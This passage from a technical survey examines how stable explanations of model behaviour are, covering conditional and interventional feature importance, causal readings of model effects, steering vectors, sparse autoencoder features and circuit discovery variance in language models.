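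Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In their loan experiment, simulated applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average value, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, since the test itself changed each feature without adjusting the others.

In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group, conditional scores identified more of the 40 than interventional scores did. Interventional scores did about as well once they switched to a model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

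Conditional averaging is also harder to do in practice because, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, it requires a further model of how the features are related. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP software use interventional averaging by default.

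Interventional averaging measures the right quantity for a claim about what changing a feature does to a model, but it may average over inputs that the claim was never meant to cover. A conditional score instead measures how informative the feature's value is about the output. All four models in the table have the same conditional scores, so those scores cannot show whether changing x1 would raise the output by 0.5, 5.5 or not at all.

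### Effects on the model and effects in the world

Keeping the other features fixed may also be the wrong comparison because a real change in one feature can cause changes in others. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, describe an artificial world in which parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise.

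Suppose a model has learned the salary equation exactly. If P rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays fixed, the predicted salary falls by 0.75. If funding changes according to the first equation, funding rises by 1.75 and the predicted salary rises by 1. Partial dependence gives only the fall. To calculate the rise, an analyst needs to know how income affects funding, which the salary model doesn't include.

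Trained models can also get the direct effect wrong. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from this world. At fixed funding, its predictions rose with parental income, although true salaries fall. An accurate description of the forest would therefore give the wrong sign for the direct effect of parental income on salary.

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the familiar example of ice cream sales and drownings, which both increase in hot weather. If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, entering a higher sales figure raises the prediction, but banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings.

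They then identify conditions under which an effect on a model does reveal a cause in the world. For a yes-or-no feature, they measure the average change in the predicted probability when the feature goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same. This average is non-zero for direct causes of the outcome, and zero for everything else, if

- the model gives the exact probability of the outcome for each combination of features,
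- the data include every relevant variable,
- no feature is a consequence of the outcome, and
- the statistical dependences in the data match those that the causal structure implies (*faithfulness*).

The two-feature data do not meet these conditions. They contain no cases where x1 and x2 differ, so the model x1 and the model x2 fit equally well but imply different causes. High accuracy is not enough even with ordinary data. On simulated insurance claims, a logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. The six largest effects in the regression all belonged to direct causes of the claim cost, but the fourth-largest effect in the forest belonged to a severe accident, which was not a direct cause.

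The data may leave out a direct cause of the outcome. If a recorded feature influences this hidden cause, the feature has a non-zero effect on the model, and changing it would change the outcome. If the hidden cause influences the feature, as hot weather influences ice cream sales, the feature still has a non-zero effect on the model, but changing it would not change the outcome. Cheng and colleagues call such a feature a *proxy* and accept it as a substitute for the hidden cause. This substitution is reasonable for checking whether a model relies on sensible information, but not for deciding what to change.

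Hidden variables can also produce non-zero effects for features that are neither causes nor proxies. Checking whether a feature is associated with the outcome removes some of these false positives. If a hidden cause has no recorded feature as its direct cause or effect, Cheng and colleagues advise against any causal interpretation. In their simulations, agreement between the direct causes and the features with non-zero effects was 84% to 99% when every hidden cause was directly connected to a recorded feature, and 69% to 86% when some were not. The first range counts proxies as correct, so it overstates how often changing a feature would change the outcome.

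These results concern whether a feature is a cause, but someone planning a change also needs to know how large its effect is. Zhao and Hastie (2019) observe in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that partial dependence has the same formula as a standard adjustment for confounding. The curve estimates the feature's average effect on the actual outcome if the model predicts that outcome well, the other features account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and the feature influences none of the other features. The school example violates the last condition because income influences funding.

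Their own example uses models that predict house prices around Boston. Predicted prices hardly changed as air pollution rose to a certain level, then dropped above it. They assumed that pollution didn't influence the other features, but left open whether the drop was causal or due to a missing common cause.

Setting an input directly normally rules out confounding of its effect on the model's output. But *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* notes that when the features are recognizable properties of an image instead of individual pixels, an unmeasured factor can influence both a property and the output.

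### Carrying an effect to another population

*Transportability* concerns whether an effect measured in one population also holds in another. If the model is fixed, the local effect at a given input cannot change, but the mix of inputs can. In the credit model, the average slope for loan length would rise from zero to 0.32 if 90% of loans were secured. An analyst who knows the slope for each loan type can calculate the new average without querying the model again. An average effect is the same in both populations if the features it depends on have the same distribution in each. Otherwise, the analyst has to recalculate it.

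Recalculation requires local effects for every combination in the new population, including any that were missing from the old one. Suppose the system that records x2 breaks and returns random values between 0 and 1. The model is unchanged, but it now regularly receives inputs that used to be impossible. As a result, the rise in ALE as x1 goes from 0.5 to 1 increases from 0.5 to 1.125, the same value partial dependence gave originally.

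An effect in the world can also change because the process between the feature and the outcome changes. Zhao and Hastie recount a case in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients died less often because a policy sent them directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. In that setting, asthma may even have lowered the risk of death by triggering the policy.

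At a hospital without the policy, patients with asthma could be at much higher risk, but the model would still rate them as safer. Recording asthma lowers the predicted risk by the same amount at both hospitals, so testing the model alone would not reveal the problem. The finding would hold at the new hospital only if it treated patients with asthma the same way as the first.

Adding intensive care to the model as a feature would make the policy an explicit condition, like loan type in the claim about loan length. But if staff always followed the policy, the records contain no patients with both asthma and pneumonia who received ordinary care. As with unequal values of x1 and x2, the model's prediction for such patients would depend on how it happened to extrapolate. Finding out their real risk under ordinary care would require data from somewhere that doesn't follow the policy.

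## Steering directions and learned features inside language models

A language model computes many unlabelled intermediate quantities, and researchers intervene on these too. They might remove one internal feature, see that the model no longer names the right country, and conclude that the feature represents countries. As with account age, an effect in one prompt may not hold in others. Here the background is the prompt and everything else the network computes from it.

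### Ways to intervene inside a network

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its *activation*. The last layer produces a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Most experiments measure how an edit changes these logits or probabilities.

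In *ablation*, researchers set an internal value to zero or to its average and measure how the output changes. In *activation patching*, they instead replace the value with its value from another run. For example, they could copy part of an activation from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris and check whether the model now answers "Japan". A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to an activation to encourage some behaviour, such as honesty, and they then measure how much more likely that behaviour becomes.

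A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ constant + Σ zⱼ·dⱼ.

Each direction dⱼ belongs to one *feature*, and zⱼ is how active that feature is. Most features have zⱼ = 0 in any one prompt. Ablating feature j subtracts zⱼ·dⱼ from the activation, and steering with feature j adds a chosen multiple of dⱼ.

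### The same steering vector in different prompts

Early papers on steering vectors mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each question separately. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a particular behaviour or attitude. To build each vector, they recorded the activation at the answer that matched the behaviour and at the answer that did not, and averaged the differences:

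steering vector = average of (activation with matching answer − activation with other answer).

They then added multiples of the vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, while two chat models answered new questions. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour, and calculated how fast this difference rose with the multiplier. The slopes varied widely for every behaviour. In several datasets, nearly half the questions had negative slopes, so on those questions the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was supposed to encourage.

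Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had randomized whether the matching answer was A or B, but some vectors still worked better when it was A and others when it was B. The label is a background condition that changes the effect, like loan type in the credit model. In many datasets, though, most of the variation remained unexplained.

They also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. Developers usually steer a model towards something it doesn't already do, so transfer may be worst in the cases where they most need it.

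Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training data that predict how reliably steering works. They tested 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the two models in the earlier work. Steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. All seven ways of writing the training prompts gave a positive average effect, and none was clearly best.

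One predictor was how well the individual training differences agreed with their average. Braun and colleagues measured this by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when agreement was high. The other predictor was how cleanly the activations for matching and non-matching answers separated along the steering direction. The two predictors were correlated, so these results don't show that each adds information beyond the other. Both can be measured before steering the model, and they predict which vectors are unreliable but not which prompts will reverse the effect.

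More training data would probably not have prevented the reversals. Repeated draws of 200 to 500 training samples gave almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. An average can be precise even when the effects it summarises differ, as with the average slope of zero for loan length. A longer follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), suggests that a single fixed direction is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way. That would explain both predictors, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions.

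### Removing one learned feature in many contexts

Sparse autoencoder features might be more consistent than steering vectors, since each one is supposed to capture a single concept. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used three autoencoders with about 65,000 features each, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and calculated

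effect = logits without the feature − logits with the feature.

Both runs used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, so that the autoencoder's errors would not count as an effect of the feature. Each effect has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, so it is a point in a space of about 256,000 dimensions, and the effects of one feature form a cloud of points in that space. Removing the feature always changes the activation along the same line at the layer where the researchers intervene, so any difference in the direction of the effects on the logits must come from the later layers.

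For two groups of features, Hoang and colleagues scaled every effect to length 1 and tested each cloud for a series of shapes, starting with the most specific.

The first group of features was tied to facts. An automated search had selected them as the ones needed to change the country that the model gives for a city without changing other attributes, such as its language. The second group was tied to operations on the prompt. One task was to find where a sequence of random words had appeared earlier and repeat the word that had followed it. Another was to complete rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin". The remaining tasks were matching trigger words to labels and translating words after a few examples. Hoang and colleagues kept features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of a task's examples and passed a similar test within most families of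 prompts.

The table adds up the results for the three autoencoders. It leaves out 8,750 fact features with too few measurable effects.

| Shape of the cloud | Main test | Features tied to facts | Features tied to operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | Average cosine similarity between contexts is at least 0.80 | 25 | 3 |
| One line, in both directions | One dimension captures at least 80%, with at least 15% of contexts on each side | 14 | 0 |
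| Several distinct directions | Contexts fall into two to four groups, each with similar effects | 12 | 0 |
| A few dimensions | One to eight dimensions capture most of the cloud, or of the variation around its average | 2,032 | 3 |
| Diffuse | Effects spread over many dimensions | 2,589 | 74 |
| No label | No shape fits | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | | 10,632 | 239 |

Only 0.2% of the fact features and 1.3% of the operation features had effects in one consistent direction. The two groups differ mainly in the share of features whose effects span only a few dimensions, which is 19% for facts and 1.3% for operations. Removing a fact feature might make the model favour rival countries in one sentence and change the language it expects in another, but fact features are more likely than operation features to have only a few kinds of effect.

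The selection rules may account for some of this contrast. An operation feature had to be active in nearly every prompt of a task, while a fact feature could be active in only a few. A feature that is active in more prompts has more chances to show varied effects. The results also varied by autoencoder, with the share of fact features that had effects in a few dimensions at 14% for one and 36% for another. All the results come from one layer of one small model, and more than half the features in each group received no label.

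The test for a single direction is also demanding, because it covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit of "France" by exactly 1 in every prompt. It also changes thousands of other logits, and these changes have a combined length of 2 and are unrelated from one prompt to the next. The cosine similarity between any two effects is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, far below 0.80, even though the effect on "France" never varies.

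Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that respond to only one word and measured the effect on that word's logit, using seven combinations of model and autoencoder. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, the deletions lowered the logit by a statistically significant amount. The direction of the effect was therefore fairly consistent, but its size varied. The average drop was 0.52 for numbers and 0.06 for ordinary nouns, and only 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1.

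The results also depended on who had trained the autoencoder. With one family of autoencoders, the word returned to within twice its original rank in 96% to 98% of cases, as if other features had compensated. With two other families, the word's rank did not recover. Cho and colleagues suspect that differences in training method explain this. A claim about "the feature for this word" therefore has to specify which autoencoder it applies to.

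An explanation also has to name the intervention. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained autoencoders on a toy network in which the true direction of each input was known. Ablating a feature that matched the right direction almost perfectly could have no effect, because the feature was never active when its input was present. This happened for 2 of 22 matched features in a good autoencoder and 17 of 22 in a poor one. Adding the same direction to the activation could still change the output strongly. Similarly, in the credit model, setting account age to 0 changes nothing for most applicants, but setting it to 0.51 raises their scores.

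### From a small edit to the full edit

Researchers usually find features by checking which ones are active when a behaviour occurs, and only later intervene on them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine whether such discovery scores predict the effect of the intervention. They compare the scores with an estimate based on the gradient:

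estimated effect = average over prompts of Σ (change in each activation value × slope of the output in that value).

One backward pass per prompt is enough to estimate the effects of thousands of edits without running each one.

Like any prediction from a slope, the estimate can be inaccurate for larger changes. Suppose an analyst ablates each numerical feature of the refused applicant in the running example by setting it to zero. The gradient correctly predicts changes in score of −0.15 for income and −0.20 for loan length. For account age, it predicts −5.05, but the actual change is −0.05, so the estimate has the right sign but is about 100 times too large.

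Guo and colleagues tested the gradient estimate on four models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For small steering steps, the estimate had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and the median ratio of actual to estimated effect was between 1.000 and 1.001, depending on the model. For a second set of features, they tried steps as large as each feature's highest observed activity. The actual effect then differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. With steps five times as large, this share rose to between 65% and 74%.

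These figures combine the effects of a push in each direction, so they can miss effects that are not equal and opposite. At the top of the account-age spike, for example, raising or lowering the value by 0.005 reduces the score by 0.05, but combining the two pushes would give a slope of zero.

Guo and colleagues also ablated single features. Among ablations with any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97%. A prediction based on how the output varied with the feature's activity across prompts was right in only 17% to 35%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the second method, which used only the last token. Many features were inactive there, so the method predicted no effect, which counted as wrong. Versions that averaged over all tokens removed most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

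In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first hardly changes this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though the first edit is four times as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, but the pattern was common. Among candidates from the same discovery method, the feature with the largest steering effect ranked first by the gradient estimate in 16 of 28 cases and by the method's own ranking in 3.

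They prove that no score based only on natural activations and outputs can solve this problem in general. If an edit moves the activation in a direction that never varies across the observed prompts, many networks would give the same outputs on those prompts but respond differently to the edit, like the two-feature models in the previous section. Gradients can distinguish such networks because they are computed from the network itself.

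In the experiments, more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed prompts varied. This is less striking given how few prompts were in each group. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same answer and length, which left at most eleven per group, and the activations from eleven prompts can vary in at most ten directions out of hundreds or thousands.

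The gradient estimate is an average over prompts, so an accurate estimate doesn't mean the effect is stable. But researchers have to calculate the gradient for each prompt anyway, so they could report the spread with almost no extra computation.

### States the network never reaches by itself

Changing one input feature can produce combinations such as pregnant men, and edits inside a network can create the same kind of problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the natural activations for some category lie in a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and two of them are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that, with enough patches, patching produces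 points outside nearly any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

They then measured three common methods on real networks. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. One of the methods simply replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Hoang and colleagues' baseline is also a reconstruction, so some of the variation in their clouds could reflect how the later layers handle slightly unnatural activations.

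Such a state does no harm if its unusual part doesn't affect the later layers. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with W·v = 0 doesn't change the result, because W·(h + v) = W·h. But an edit can activate a pathway that natural inputs never activate, like the extra term in the two-feature model that is zero for every real input. The output may then match the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason, or the edit may have side effects that appear only in other contexts.

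Grant and colleagues use small constructed networks to show that these harmful cases are possible, but they do not show how often the cases occur in language models. They also stress that whether an unnatural state matters depends on the claim being made. An engineer who only wants to know what a steering vector will do in a deployed system needs to know its effect in those unnatural states.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop, with the days in order. The researchers then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, or along a curve fitted through the averages.

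Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle of some paths the model gave more probability to unrelated tokens than to any one of the expected answers. The geometry suggests that this happened because the straight line passes through states that no ordinary question about weekdays would produce. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre and at least 0.8 from every day.

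The effect of a steering vector can therefore change as the researcher increases the multiplier, even within a single prompt. Moving one day further along the loop has a much more uniform effect than adding the vector. The same contrast appeared for months, letters and ages. However, Wurgaft and colleagues could fit the curves because they already knew the possible answers and their order, and nobody has a comparable list of intermediate states for a behaviour like honesty.

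### A stable role without a stable direction

Hoang and colleagues suggest that a feature can have a stable role even though its effects point in many directions. For example, removing a feature that helps the model copy a word should lower the logit for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another, and if it lowered the same logits every time, it would not be a copying feature.

In a hypothetical example, removing a perfect copying feature lowers the logit of the correct word by exactly 1 and changes nothing else. Across 64 prompts, each with a different word to copy, the effect on the correct word's logit is always −1. But when the effects are compared across all logits, the cosine similarity between any two is 0, and the best eight dimensions capture only 12.5% of the cloud of effects, so the feature fails every test for a simple shape.

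The definition of a stable effect allows for this because a claim already has to specify its output, and a rule can select that output from the prompt. For copying, the rule could be "the word that followed the earlier appearance of this sequence". Adding loan type to the claim about loan length works the same way.

The researcher has to choose the rule before looking at the effects. Otherwise almost any feature would qualify, because removing it will always lower some token's logit, and the researcher could then describe the feature's role as supporting that token. A copying feature would produce a diffuse cloud of effects, but so could a feature with no consistent role.

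Evidence for stable roles in Gemma-2-2B is so far indirect. In one of the three autoencoders, removing the nine features selected for matching trigger words to labels cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on prompts the model had originally answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average, so the selected features clearly matter as a group. In another autoencoder, however, removing the five features selected for copying reduced accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for similar features. Neither result shows whether any single feature supports the right answer in each prompt. Removing one feature at a time and recording the change in the right answer's logit on each prompt would test that directly.

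The steering vectors that Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues tested do not meet this wider definition either. Both groups already measured the effect on the matching answer, whether it was labeled A or B, and the effect still went in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions in the later experiments.

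## Circuits found on one set of prompts

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. Researchers usually find circuits by averaging over many prompts, so a circuit may not describe how the model handles any particular prompt.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

Most circuit studies treat a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An *edge* carries one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small, an early language model that many of these studies use, has about 30,000 edges.

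Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, illustrate the procedure with subject-verb agreement. It starts from a *clean* prompt, such as "The book on the table", and a *corrupted* one that calls for a different answer, such as "The books on the table". The output M is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural ones. The behaviour to explain is the change in M between the two prompts:

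Q = M(clean) − M(corrupted).

To test a circuit, researchers run the clean prompt but hold every edge outside the circuit at its value from the corrupted run. *Faithfulness* is the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = Q with only the circuit active / Q in the full model.

If M rises from −0.3 to 0.5 in the full model and from −0.3 to 0.42 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.72/0.80, or 90%.

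Activation patching can measure each edge's effect exactly, but it needs a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates all the effects together from gradients. Researchers average each edge's score over the prompts, keep the edges with the largest absolute averages, and remove any that no longer connect to the rest.

Suppose the lender's software computes the credit model's loan term in two pieces, 0.4·g·x2 for secured loans and −0.4·(1 − g)·x2 for unsecured ones. For each applicant, the clean input has the loan length that gives the higher score (1 if secured, 0 if unsecured), and the corrupted input has the opposite length. Each piece then contributes 0.4 for one loan type and nothing for the other. If half the loans are secured, both pieces have an average score of 0.2, the same as a piece that contributed 0.2 for everyone. A circuit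 containing both is perfectly faithful, although no applicant's score depends on both. If 60% of loans are secured and the circuit is limited to one piece, the analyst will keep the piece for secured loans and report a faithfulness of 60%, which is the average of 100% for secured loans and zero for unsecured ones.

### Resampling variance and conductance

Wu and colleagues study three kinds of variance. *Resampling variance* means that the circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution, and *rephrasing variance* means that it changes when they reword the prompts. *Sample-wise variance* means that the circuit is faithful overall but its faithfulness scores differ greatly between individual prompts.

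They trace part of the resampling variance to the way EAP-IG applies Integrated Gradients to values inside the network. As the input moves in K small steps from corrupted to clean, EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation a by the average slope of the output in that activation. *Conductance* multiplies each slope by the change that occurs during the same step:

EAP-IG score = (total change in a) · (1/K)·Σ (slope at step k),

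conductance score = Σ (slope at step k) · (change in a during step k).

Conductance and EAP-IG agree if the activation changes at a steady rate, but activations in a non-linear network often don't. In an example from the proof, an activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three equal stretches, and the slope of the output with respect to the activation is 1, 0 and 1. The activation therefore changes the output by 2/3, which is its conductance score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3, which gives about 1.11. A second activation rises steadily by 3 with a slope of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1 and scores 1 on both methods. EAP-IG thus ranks the first activation above the second, even though the second changes the output more.

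Wu and colleagues proved that conductance always gets this order right when the output is a sum of separate branches, but the proof doesn't cover branches that interact. They also compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts, on three tasks and models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured overlap by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The circuits found with conductance generally overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, but they weren't consistently more faithful.

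An edge's effect varies between prompts even when it is calculated exactly, so a better approximation can't remove all the variance. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exact edge effects for individual prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With a gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

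They then repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled datasets for each of several tasks and models. The average overlap was 0.561, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The method's settings can change the circuit even more than resampling does. In one Llama model, overlap with the most typical circuit fell to 0.086 when they changed how EAP-IG combined scores and which replacement values it used.

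### Sample-wise variance and weak behaviour

Wu and colleagues argue that much of the sample-wise variance comes from the faithfulness metric. They measure *unfaithfulness* as |1 − faithfulness|, so zero is best. They found a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each sentence in one template, and unfaithfulness was low for most sentences but still reached 20 for one. For that sentence, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while some larger circuits reached about 80.

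Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by Q, so a small Q magnifies errors. An error of 0.02 in the circuit's output gives an unfaithfulness of 0.04 when Q is 0.5 and 20 when Q is 0.001. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, sentences with a small Q generally had higher unfaithfulness but smaller absolute errors. This pattern was weaker or absent for some templates and circuit sizes.

They also found that when the behaviour is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more while the others hardly change, which they call *selective contribution scaling*. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore leaves out a larger share of the total contribution when the behaviour is weak.

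To stop a few weak prompts from dominating, they recommend summing Q over all prompts for the circuit and for the full model, then dividing the circuit's total by the model's. But this allows errors to cancel. If Q is 0.4 on each of two prompts for the full model, but 0.6 and 0.2 for the circuit, the combined faithfulness is 1. Reporting the absolute error for each prompt would avoid both problems.

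### Different circuits for different templates

To study rephrasing, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small, making the circuits large enough to bring average unfaithfulness below 0.2. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many edges, but the overlap between the groups was almost zero. A circuit averaged over all the templates would therefore mix edges that rarely matter for the same sentence.

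The circuits also varied by template on two other tasks and in Pythia-160M, though they didn't always form such distinct groups. One task was to complete a range of years with a later year. Its templates differ only in the tens digit of the first year, and most of the circuits formed a continuum.

In one case, Wu and colleagues tested a sentence pair with a circuit found on a different pair. The two test sentences began "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents". M for the clean sentence was +0.120 in the full model and +0.072 with the pair's own circuit. With a circuit from a pair about senators who like to watch television, M was −0.224, so the model favoured the wrong verb form. The two circuits had 754 and 712 edges and shared about 164. The reverse swap worked better. With the teachers circuit, M for the senators sentence was +0.257, compared with +0.353 in the full model.

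Wu and colleagues conclude that the borrowed circuit pushed the output in the wrong direction, but they don't report M for the corrupted sentence, which is needed to confirm this. If it was −0.3, for example, the circuit moved the output slightly in the right direction but not far enough. The circuit didn't transfer in either case.

The two pairs also differ in where the changed words are. In the teachers pair, the last word changes, so the information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the senators pair, the changed words come earlier, and attention heads have to move the information to that position. An edge scores highly only if its value differs between the clean and corrupted runs, so the two circuits would differ somewhat even if the model had one general mechanism for agreement.

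*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence with a different method, one that traces the signals that make each attention head attend to a particular token. The prompts resembled "After Ann and Bob arrived, Bob gave a book to", where the answer is Ann. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they clustered by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

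One head that copies the recipient's name appeared in both GPT-2 clusters but received very different signals. The signal seemed to mark the second item in a pair when the recipient came second, and reflected more general cues about sentence structure when the recipient came first. These descriptions come from an automated procedure that uses a language model, so they are only suggestive. The result still shows that two circuits can share a component that responds to different information in each.

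The size of the units also affects how consistent a circuit appears. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They defined each example's circuit as its top 10% of units, and the task's circuit as the units that were in at least half of the example circuits. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit when the units were heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

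The high figure is weak evidence of a task-specific mechanism, because different tasks had largely the same heads and blocks in their circuits. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their tasks. The scoring method also affected a circuit's components more than the task did. For heads and blocks, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and another method had an overlap of 0.23.

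### Evidence for shared mechanisms

Other experiments found more overlap between circuits from different prompts. When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased their prompts, the average overlap was 0.799, higher than when they resampled the data. This doesn't contradict the near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small, because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual sentences, and they didn't paraphrase the agreement task.

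*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of a set of attention heads tied to the task. These heads also produced the same outputs for both kinds of prompt, which is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than overlap alone.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 7 to 27 billion parameters that judge text, for example by rating its grammar from 1 to 5. Circuits for reworded instructions overlapped with the original circuits about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Renaming the prompt's field labels reduced the overlap noticeably. The models used a common core for ratings and yes-or-no answers,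 but different components near the output.

A circuit can also persist as a prompt gets longer. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) gave three models (2 to 8 billion parameters) one to ten examples of a simple pattern, such as a third word that repeats the first. Largely the same attention heads mattered regardless of the number of examples, but their effects grew up to eightfold. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on one-example prompts with the repeat-the-first rule rose from 17% to 88% when Wessel replaced the outputs of the relevant heads with those from ten-example prompts. The prompt format never changed, so this is evidence that the circuit is stable across different numbers of examples, but it doesn't show whether the circuit is stable across templates.

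### Stability and generalization

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats stability as a property of a model that researchers can measure and use to predict its failures. Sun keeps the scores of all edges instead of selecting only the top ones, and calls the full list a *soft circuit*. Sun then divides a task into subtasks and compares how their soft circuits rank the edges. The model is *circuit stable* if the average rank correlation between subtasks exceeds a chosen threshold for every division considered.

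Sun divided addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks, one for each pairing of lengths from one to eight digits. With a threshold of 0.6, the soft circuits fell into about five families, including one for problems with a longer first number and another for those with a longer second number. Although order doesn't affect a sum, swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases. The number of families depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 all 64 subtasks belonged to one family.

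A model should sometimes use different circuits for similar prompts. Sun gave phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, logical expressions containing only "not", "True" and "False". Adding parentheses to these expressions doesn't change the answer, but phi-1.5 used different circuits for expressions with and without them, and its performance fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should treat the two forms differently. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, and its performance was much steadier.

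Sun also found that asking two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to reason step by step raised both accuracy and circuit stability on sports questions. But the subtasks were random splits of one dataset, so this experiment measured resampling variance. All these results are correlations from a few tasks, and none shows that making a circuit more stable would improve generalization.

Models don't always fail when their circuits differ between prompts. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the circuits depended on the template, but the full model very rarely favoured the wrong answer. Sun's approach would predict failures mainly on unfamiliar templates, which Wu and colleagues didn't test.

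### Circuits with provable guarantees

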